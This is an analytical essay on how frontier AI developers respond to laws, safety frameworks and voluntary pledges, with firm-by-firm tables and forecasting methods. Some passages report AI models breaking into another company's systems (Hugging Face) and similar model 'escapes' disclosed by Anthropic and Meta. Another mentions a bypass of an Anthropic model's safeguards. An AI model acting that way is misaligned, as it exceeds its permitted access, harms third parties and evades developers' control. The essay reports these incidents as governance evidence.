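# How Far General Predictions About AI Developers' Responses to Governance Hold Across Firms

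## The firms, the rules and what a prediction about them says

People who design AI governance measures, such as laws, liability rules, limits on computing power and pledges to governments, have to predict how AI companies will respond. The companies that matter most are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Someone drafting a reporting law needs to guess whether firms will report honestly, and someone proposing a cap on computing power needs to guess what firms would do instead of training bigger models. Because there is little evidence about any single firm, most predictions are about what "developers" or "labs" do in general. They draw on economics, older regulated industries and a few years' experience with about a dozen companies.

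A common prediction is that developers will weaken their safety commitments when rivals do. Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. It did so when it rewrote its safety framework, the published rules for how it tests its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

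People who agree with the prediction may still expect different things, depending on what they take "weaken" to mean. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards but had cut back promises about future models, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing one. Those promises were already conditional, because a footnote in the older policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. Someone reading the policy could count the rewrite as a large weakening, while someone watching only how Anthropic handled its current models could count it as none.

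The phrase "when rivals do" is also unclear. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and it would still keep its safeguards more protective. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the trigger is the state of the market. If similarly capable public models have few protections, Google can judge that its own model adds little risk. Anthropic acted before the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers pressed on. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. None of the three companies named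 a rival's change to its safety framework as the trigger, though that is the most literal reading of the prediction.

### The developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. A nonprofit foundation controls it, and Microsoft holds a large minority stake. Most of OpenAI's income comes from ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its investors include Amazon and Google. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay to use Claude.

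Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the shareholder votes. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose main businesses are satellite internet and rocket launches. Microsoft earns most of its money from cloud computing and business software, and it both trains its own models and sells OpenAI's. Amazon gets most of its sales from retail and most of its profit from cloud computing.

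The leading Chinese developers are just as mixed. Alibaba is a listed online retailer with a cloud business, and ByteDance is a private company that sells advertising on its video apps. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, while younger companies such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu have depended heavily on investors' money. Several of these developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

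These differences should affect how each firm responds, unless competition makes all firms alike. Meta could go a year without a leading model and still collect its advertising revenue, whereas Anthropic sells little besides its models. The evidence is also uneven across firms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. A prediction about weakening a safety framework therefore does not yet apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

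### Four kinds of governance measure

Safety laws are binding, and breaking them carries a legal penalty. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarised the main ones for developers' staff. California's SB 53 covers any company that has begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of computing power, or compute. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies can comply by following a Code of Practice, among other ways. New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of the 15 days California generally allows.

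Liability law lets a court order a developer to compensate people after its model has harmed them. Under a negligence rule, the victims must show that the developer took too little care, while under strict liability the developer must pay however careful it was. Either rule changes behaviour only by making developers expect to pay for harm. That expectation is weak in a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award.

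Compute limits restrict the computing power that a developer may use or buy. A ceiling on the size of training runs would be one example. Another, already in force, is the United States export controls that restrict which AI chips Chinese developers can buy. The FLOP figures in the California and European laws determine whom those laws cover, but don't limit how large a model a company may train.

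Safety frameworks began as voluntary pledges, which carry no legal penalty. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so what a company once wrote as a promise may have become an obligation. This gives companies a reason to promise less, regardless of what their rivals do. It has also led companies to produce more documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California and European rules, and Anthropic keeps a similar compliance document apart from its main policy.

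Microsoft's case shows that a law can lead a firm to weaken a pledge. The company used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) records that Microsoft's list of changes gave the reason as alignment "with regulatory obligations". The European code calls for a review at least every twelve months, and it would be wrong to count the edit as a response to competitors.

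### The parts of a testable prediction

A prediction that someone can later mark right or wrong has five parts: a condition, an outcome level, a quantifier, a time limit and a baseline.

The condition is the event firms respond to. If that event is a law, it matters whether the law has been proposed, has passed, is in force or is being enforced. New York's act has passed but takes effect on 1 January 2027, while California's has been in force since January 2026. Companies that signed the European code had to follow it from August 2025, a year before enforcement was due to begin. A proposal mainly gives a firm something to lobby about. Once the law passes, the firm's lawyers have a text to work from, but a sceptical firm may change little until the first fine. A prediction about how developers will respond to a law could therefore be true at one stage and false at the next.

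The outcome level is the kind of behaviour being predicted: what a firm says, signs, publishes, does in practice or lobbies for. These can differ, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Its published framework still had the clause that allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival did, and a forecaster who had read only that clause would have expected OpenAI to loosen them. In practice, it was tightening them. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, looked as though it might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack skills. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of training, kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold, and began rewriting the framework.

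Policymakers usually care about what firms do in practice, which is also the hardest thing for outsiders to check. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described how the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Published documents are easier to check but are weaker evidence of what a firm does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warned that a company may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or the reverse. A firm's lobbying can differ from both its practice and its published documents. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow development, but also urged it to bring its policy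 positions into line with its stated safety commitments.

The quantifier sets how many firms the prediction covers: all, most, or one in particular, such as the leader. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, and sorted each substantive change by direction. In nine of twelve revisions, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. This is consistent with a prediction that most revisions weaken commitments, but not with a prediction that all do. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, of April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. A separate review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also judged it an improvement overall, though with a thin section on governance. The leader may need a separate prediction. Anthropic has promised to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor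 will soon have one, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A time limit stops a prediction from staying open until it comes true, but it has to suit each firm's pace. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, while OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, was still the latest in Zhu's collection in September 2026. A six-month window therefore gives Anthropic several chances to weaken its policy and may give OpenAI none. Circumstances can also change within a short window. OpenAI described its pause on 18 August, and two weeks later it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

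Forecasters leave out the baseline, what firms would have done anyway, more often than any other part of a prediction. In Zhu's collection, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Each of the twelve revisions contained at least one such change. A forecast that a developer's next revision will weaken something is therefore almost sure to be right whatever rivals do, which makes it uninformative.

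The 75 per cent figure depends partly on how the changes were coded. Zhu used language models for the first coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. On a sample of fifty commitments, coding by two other models gave 77 and 78 per cent weakenings, compared with 85 per cent in Zhu's own codes. Zhu also counted changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment as weakenings, and excluding them lowers the overall share to 70 per cent. These issues do not change the direction of the finding. The larger problem for the opening prediction is that Zhu did not test what caused the changes, and rivals were loosening their own frameworks for much of the period, so the figure does not cleanly measure how firms act when rivals leave their frameworks unchanged.

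### Five ways to respond to pressure

"Comply" and "resist" are too coarse to describe most of these outcomes. *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), by the organisational theorist Christine Oliver, lists five responses in rising order of resistance: acquiesce, compromise, avoid, defy and manipulate. Earlier theorists had mostly described organisations as conforming to the demands of governments, professions and public opinion.

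OpenAI acquiesced when it wrote its compliance document for the California and European rules. xAI compromised over the European code by signing the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Avoidance, in Oliver's sense, includes leaving the territory where the pressure applies. Meta did this in 2024 when it withheld its upcoming multimodal models from the European Union, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta's later refusal to sign the European code was a limited form of defiance. As Kodama and Chen explain, a company that declines the code is still bound by the AI Act and must show by other means that it complies.

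Oliver used "manipulate" neutrally, for any active attempt to change the demands or the people who make them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* fits the category because it asks governments for harmonised transparency rules and for interventions that would help developers pace their work together.

The same firm can appear in several of these categories. Meta avoided one European rule, defied another instrument, and in April 2026 added 57 commitments to its safety framework. "Meta resists regulation" is therefore a poor starting point for a forecaster, and "Meta will decline to sign a voluntary code that goes beyond the law" is a better one. Oliver also proposed conditions under which resistance becomes more likely, including weak legal coercion, little dependence on whoever applies the pressure, demands that conflict with the organisation's goals, and little gain in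 reputation or efficiency from complying. These are hypotheses about organisations in general, and she had no AI companies to test them on.

### Laws, tendencies and mechanisms

Suppose a rival weakens its commitments and Google DeepMind responds by strengthening its own. Whether this refutes the opening prediction depends on what kind of claim the prediction was. If it was a strict law, the response must follow whenever the condition holds, so one exception refutes it, but hardly anyone who makes predictions about AI developers means them as strict laws.

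John Stuart Mill described a weaker kind of claim in his essay *On the Definition of Political Economy* (1836). Not all heavy bodies fall, since balloons do not, but all heavy bodies tend to fall, because gravity pulls even on a balloon that the air is holding up. Mill thought the laws of economics were of this type. A cause always pushes in its own direction, but other causes may push harder. On this reading, competition presses on Google DeepMind as much as on any other developer, but something outweighed it.

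The social theorist Jon Elster asked for less than a general law in *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998). He defined a mechanism as a common, recognisable causal pattern that is triggered under conditions we usually cannot state, or whose net effect we cannot predict. Sometimes we do not know which of two mechanisms will be triggered. The child of an alcoholic may drink because the parent did, or may refuse to drink for the same reason. In other cases both are triggered and have opposite effects. A higher income tax makes an extra hour of work less rewarding, but it also leaves people poorer and so more inclined to work, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

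Safety commitments fit Elster's account fairly well. A rival that loosens its rules can ship sooner, which gives other firms a reason to follow, but also gives a firm the chance to market itself as the careful one. Anthropic's policy contains both patterns. The company will not commit alone to its most demanding recommendations, but it promises a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcomed that promise as support for a race to the top, but worried that other companies would use the rewritten policy to excuse lowering their own commitments.

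A claim about a tendency can become untestable if every exception is explained by saying that other causes were stronger. A forecaster can reduce this risk in two ways. The first is to name the likely counteracting causes beforehand, such as a recent accident or a large customer that demands safeguards, so that an exception without any of them counts as some evidence against the claim. The second is to compare rates. If firms tend to weaken their safeguards in response to rivals, they should do so more often after a rival weakens its own than at other times. If the two rates are about the same, the claim is doubtful even if nearly every firm weakens its safeguards.

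A little arithmetic shows how much one exception should matter. Suppose that, if the tendency is real, a firm's next revision will be mostly weakening with probability 0.90 after a rival has weakened, and that otherwise the probability is 0.75, which matches nine revisions in twelve. (The 0.90 is invented for the example.) Each firm that does weaken multiplies the odds in favour of the tendency by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. A firm that does not weaken multiplies them by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. With four firms that weaken and two that do not, the result is

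1.2⁴ × 0.4² ≈ 0.33,

so a forecaster who began at even odds should end at about one to three against, a probability of 25 per cent. Four out of six looks like support until someone asks what the baseline was. The calculation treats the firms as independent, which companies that watch one another are not, and the real shift should be smaller.

### The opening prediction, firm by firm

Six developers have revised a safety framework often enough to give a starting point. Amazon is excluded because it has published only one version. The counts below are for each developer's most recent revision that Zhu coded in the main sample.

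| Firm | Latest version as of September 2026 | Revision coded | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 2 (April 2026) | 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
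| SpaceXAI | June 2026 | December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Since every revision weakens something, "a rival weakens a commitment" would be a useless condition: it would almost always come true. A narrower event works better, and one kind of clause stands out, the one that says what a firm must do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Meta changed such a clause in April 2026, when its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The question for each firm could then read:

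*Suppose that between 1 January and 30 June 2027 at least one of the other five firms loosens what its framework requires when a model crosses a danger threshold. Will this firm loosen its own requirement of that kind between 1 July and 31 December 2027?*

The baseline comes from a second question about the same outcome and dates, but under the assumption that none of the other five firms loosens such a requirement in the first half of the year. A forecaster gives each firm one probability for each question, twelve in all. The opening prediction then means that the first probability is higher than the second for most developers, where "most developers" can mean at least four of the six.

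The question also needs rules for awkward cases. It can use Zhu's test for "loosen", which is met when a firm removes a requirement, narrows it, or changes "will" to "may". Moving a clause to a compliance document counts as loosening only if the new wording demands less, which is stricter than Zhu's practice. If a firm publishes nothing, the answer is no. Someone should also save dated copies of all six frameworks on 1 January, because firms sometimes change a file without changing its version number. Meta did so in March 2025, and one of the edits changed its conditions for withholding a model.

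According to Zhu's coding, Anthropic loosened such a clause in October 2024, OpenAI in April 2025, Google DeepMind in September 2025, Anthropic again in February 2026 and Meta in April 2026. Every change after the first came within about six months of a rival's. This pattern fits the opening prediction, but it would also appear if each firm loosened its rules as its own models approached the thresholds, or if, as Stelling and colleagues suggest for some changes, firms had learned that their original commitments were badly calibrated. Even a clear gap between the twin probabilities would not distinguish between these explanations, because models at all six firms are improving at the same time.

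OpenAI's and Google's frameworks already let them take rivals' behaviour into account, so either company could lower its safeguards in response to a competitor without changing its framework, and the question would resolve as "no". For OpenAI, a second question covers this case, provided that the clause survives the rewrite: will the company publicly acknowledge, by 31 December 2027, that it has adjusted its requirements because of another developer's release? OpenAI has promised to make that acknowledgement. Google's framework has no matching promise in its passage on other companies' models, so a forecaster would have to rely on what Google chooses to disclose about each release.

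## Checking a prediction against responses to binding safety laws

People often make three predictions about how developers will respond to binding safety laws: they will oppose a law before it passes, comply once it is in force, and do no more than its text requires. These predictions concern different stages and outcome levels, so a firm can confirm one and contradict another. The European Union and three American states have now passed laws aimed at frontier developers, so forecasters have some record to check. Most of that record covers what firms said, signed and published, and much less of it covers what they did under threat of a penalty.

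### What the laws require and what a breach costs

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Act gives few details of how to do this, and the Code of Practice supplies them. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that signs the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. It must also bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or no qualified evaluator is available. A developer that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

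California's SB 53 leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to verify their claims.

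California's maximum fine is much smaller than Europe's for a large company. At $1 million per violation, it is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million threshold. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, roughly the size of Alphabet, it is 0.00025 per cent, while the European maximum would be $12 billion. A prediction that Google will obey SB 53 therefore has to rest on something other than the fine, such as Google's reputation or the prospect of a harsher law.

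New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, SB 315, both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the three state laws nearly identical in their definitions and enforcement. Only a state's attorney general can enforce them. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), judged mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

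### Positions and actions by firm

A dash in the table marks an unclear public record. It is not evidence that a firm stayed silent or that it behaved well.

| Firm | EU code | SB 53 before it passed | Later state laws and bills | Published safety documents | Reported breach or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Endorsed | Supported RAISE at signing; supports Massachusetts reviews | Framework and separate compliance document | — |
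| OpenAI | Signed | Lobbied against | Supported RAISE at signing; endorsed Illinois; opposes Massachusetts reviews | Framework and separate compliance document | A watchdog alleged a breach of SB 53; OpenAI denied it |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | — | Opposes Massachusetts reviews | Framework | — |
| Meta | Refused | Lobbied against | — | Framework | — |
| Microsoft | Signed | — | — | Framework | — |
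| SpaceXAI | Signed the safety chapter only | — | — | Framework | — |

Some of these entries omit disagreement. Google signed the European code while warning that it could slow the development of AI in Europe, so a forecaster who looked only at its statements would have expected it to refuse. The dashes can also mislead, because companies often let a trade association object for them. NetChoice (2026), whose members include Google and Meta, testified against the Illinois bill, arguing that nobody could comply with the audit requirement because there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for such audits.

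### Do developers oppose laws before they pass?

The prediction was fairly accurate for SB 1047, California's first attempt at a binding safety law, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Elon Musk, whose company the bill would have covered, supported it. The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely was among the bill's most controversial parts, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills it examined from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

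SB 53, the lighter bill that followed, split the developers again. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Legislators had added a requirement for outside evaluation in July but removed it before the final version. New York's bill lost a similar requirement after what CSIS called fierce opposition. Opposition can therefore succeed even when a bill passes, and checking only whether it passed will underestimate the opposition's effect. This also means the laws now in force are a biased sample, since bills that closely matched what companies already did became law and more demanding ones mostly failed.

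OpenAI's position on SB 53 then changed almost completely. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had written to Newsom that California should not pass AI rules that could drive start-ups out of the state. Kim (2026), in a Korean-language article for iNews24, noted that letter and large donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants federal rules instead of state ones. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI's global affairs team posted on LinkedIn that it supported SB 53 and wanted it strengthened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

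OpenAI asked that developers be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches what OpenAI's own models had done to Hugging Face the month before. That break-in had not triggered any duty under SB 53, and OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily.

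The break-in cannot fully explain the reversal, because OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois bill by the time it passed in late May, two months before the break-in became public. By late May the company was also promoting what it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the basis of a national standard. Capitol News Illinois reported that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois lawmakers to pursue the same goal. Once federal legislation had stalled, OpenAI seems to have decided that matching state laws were better than differing ones. The break-in probably affected what OpenAI asked for more than whether it would accept state regulation.

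OpenAI's request for more regulation also has a commercial explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one executive's view that OpenAI could absorb the cost of the new safeguards while some competitors could not. OpenAI itself said that its tighter security had taken substantial engineering work and delayed its research, so it would gain from a law that made its rivals bear similar costs. This fits the timing of the request, but the burden on small firms explains little if the new duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic, Google and Meta could all afford to comply.

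The day before OpenAI's post, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the company was resisting a stricter bill in Massachusetts. The state Senate had passed the economic development bill in July, and its section on frontier AI would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. The bill would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allow fines of up to $3 million, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026).

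OpenAI argued that the Massachusetts reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and that states should follow Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, who leads its state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He exaggerated a real difference. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while a Massachusetts evaluator would judge how dangerous the model is, whatever the framework says, and check whether it could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

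Anthropic took the opposite side. It called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country and argued that the industry should not assess its own safety. Both companies lobbied legislators, and Google was on the side opposed to Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The House passed its own version by 148 votes to 2, without any frontier AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and had not agreed by early December. The bill will die if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

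Business models alone don't easily explain the split. Anthropic depends more heavily on selling access to its models than Google does, so delays should hurt it more. It may expect to do well in the reviews, or its leaders may be more worried about the risks. If it expects the provision to fail, it also risks less by supporting it than it appears to. A forecaster cannot distinguish between these explanations using one bill, but Anthropic also supported SB 53 when OpenAI and Meta did not, which makes a one-off tactical choice less likely.

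A company's general statements about regulation are less informative than its position on a draft law. By mid-July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for overseeing frontier models, all within five weeks, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, modelled on the US aviation regulator, that could block model releases from the day it opened. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify companies and countries.

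All three plans included independent testing before release. Within about a month, OpenAI and Google were opposing a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing. Their positions may be consistent, because both had asked for national rules and this was a state bill. Still, their support for independent testing would have been a poor basis for predicting how they would lobby. Critics of the plans also argued that large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process, while start-ups do not.

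Companies' responses to a federal bill would show whether they object to a patchwork of state laws or to the duties themselves. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A company that mainly dislikes inconsistency should accept the strong powers in exchange for a single standard, while one that dislikes outside control should try to keep the override and remove the power to block. California offers a second test, since Newsom proposed in November 2026 to add emergency shutdown powers, baseline safety standards and mandatory outside oversight. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the package would also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.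 The package goes well beyond what OpenAI requested in August.

The first prediction is therefore false as a claim about all developers. It is unclear whether it holds for most of them, because half the firms in the table have no clear position of their own on SB 53. The prediction is more accurate when it names a specific provision. OpenAI has accepted duties to publish, report and undergo an annual audit against its own rules, but has resisted frequent outside judgements of its models. It would be a mistake to extend that pattern to Anthropic, which needs its own forecast.

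### The federal reviews of mid-2026

During the same months, the US government began to review new models before their release, although no statute required developers to take part. The change started with Anthropic's Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026, and the White House began to consider an executive order on reviewing such models. The government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, and it now made similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The executive order that followed in June only set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access.

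Amazon told the government about a way to bypass the safeguards on an Anthropic model, and on 12 June the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, officials and companies had never agreed how serious such a weakness had to be to justify action. Anthropic had to negotiate a wide release. OpenAI then negotiated over GPT-5.6 with several agencies, which sometimes disagreed with one another.

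Both companies received what Axios called a nod from the government, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. Altman called the process "very productive" and said there were things to improve for next time. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI had responded earlier by signing testing agreements. Meta was not among the five companies that CSIS listed.

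These reviews are weak evidence that developers will cooperate with voluntary oversight, because OpenAI negotiated after watching the government cut off many of Anthropic's customers. The review carried no penalty, but the export controls did. A forecaster should treat the episode as something between a voluntary pledge and a binding law, and should not use it to predict what developers would do if nobody could threaten their sales.

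It also provides little evidence of how demanding the reviews were. The testing body was operating on $15 million a year, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million for the work the administration had assigned to it. Two companies negotiated with the government and then released their models, but an outsider cannot tell how large the companies' concessions were without knowing what the officials asked for.

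### Do they comply once a law is in force?

The prediction mostly holds for signatures and documents. Five of the six firms in the table signed at least the safety chapter of the European code, and all six have published a safety framework. But all six had done so before Newsom signed SB 53, so the frameworks are weak evidence of the law's causal effect. Changes that a law plainly prompted, such as the separate compliance documents at OpenAI and Anthropic, are better evidence. These documents show that legal departments reacted, but not that anyone trained or tested a model differently.

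Practice is harder to judge, partly because the laws are so new. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models for four months. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027. Even an active regulator would have had little time to investigate a complaint. Ziosi and colleagues also noted that California still had to settle basic matters such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

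The law also keeps much of the evidence confidential. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names. Until then, outsiders can't distinguish a company that has broken its reporting duties from one with nothing to report, so the absence of a publicised fine is only weak evidence of compliance.

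One public allegation shows how difficult a breach can be to establish when the parties disagree about the meaning of a sentence in the developer's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying its framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods.

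A prediction that "firms will comply with SB 53" is therefore close to untestable for now. A narrower prediction, that every covered developer will have an up-to-date framework on its website on a given date, is easy for anyone to check and will probably come true. The audits in Illinois should provide better evidence about companies' conduct from 2028, because an outsider will compare what a company does with what it promised in its framework.

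Meta is the one clear exception in the signature record. It refused to sign the code, but the AI Act still binds it. Kodama and Chen point out that a company in this position may face more requests for information, because European officials know less about how it complies. Meta apparently preferred that to the code's terms, so its refusal is not evidence that it fails to comply with the Act.

### Do they stop at the letter?

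SB 53 only partly sets the minimum standard that the idea of minimal compliance assumes. It lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but the company decides most of what it will promise on each. A developer could therefore satisfy much of the law by writing an undemanding framework and following it fully. For such a law, the useful prediction is what the company will write into its framework, since that is where it can lower the standard.

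Some behaviour fits the prediction. For example, Microsoft switched to the European code's twelve-month review interval, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The disclosures of summer 2026 do not fit the prediction. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes by their own models within days, and Constantin reported that none of these events had triggered the Californian law. OpenAI also paused some of its training, at considerable cost. Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos, though no law required it to. The three developers have very different records on legislation, and Meta had refused the European code, yet all three did more than the law required.

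But the three companies did not disclose their incidents independently. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, so OpenAI may have expected the story to come out. The other two companies made their disclosures after the subject was already in the news. It is safer to count this as one episode than as three cases of restraint. The same caution applies to OpenAI's pause, which followed a public embarrassment.

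GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts instead that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, they would routinely do more than the law requires in places with weaker rules, simply because running one system is cheaper than running several. OpenAI's single compliance document for California and Europe is a small example. Meta's 2024 decision to keep some models out of Europe is a counterexample, because a company that can afford to lose a market can avoid its rules by staying away.

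The evidence so far supports different forecasts for different kinds of duty. When a rule sets a number, such as a review interval, a company with no recent incident will probably drift towards that number. A company where something has just gone visibly wrong will probably do more than the law requires for a while. How long that lasts is unknown, because the incidents of July 2026 are less than six months old.

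## Checking a prediction against responses to voluntary pledges and outside evaluation

Voluntary pledges show how developers behave when they risk only damage to their reputation or a harsher law later. People often predict that firms will sign undemanding pledges and then keep them unevenly. Another common prediction, which concerns only what developers say, is that no leading developer will endorse slowing down while its rivals race.

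### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies' first major pledge to a government was a set of eight commitments to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting model weights from theft, paying outsiders who report weaknesses, and publishing what their models can and cannot do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

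In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to answer that question from public documents. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and looked for company documents that satisfied each one. They excluded leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

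The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The table shows the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI.

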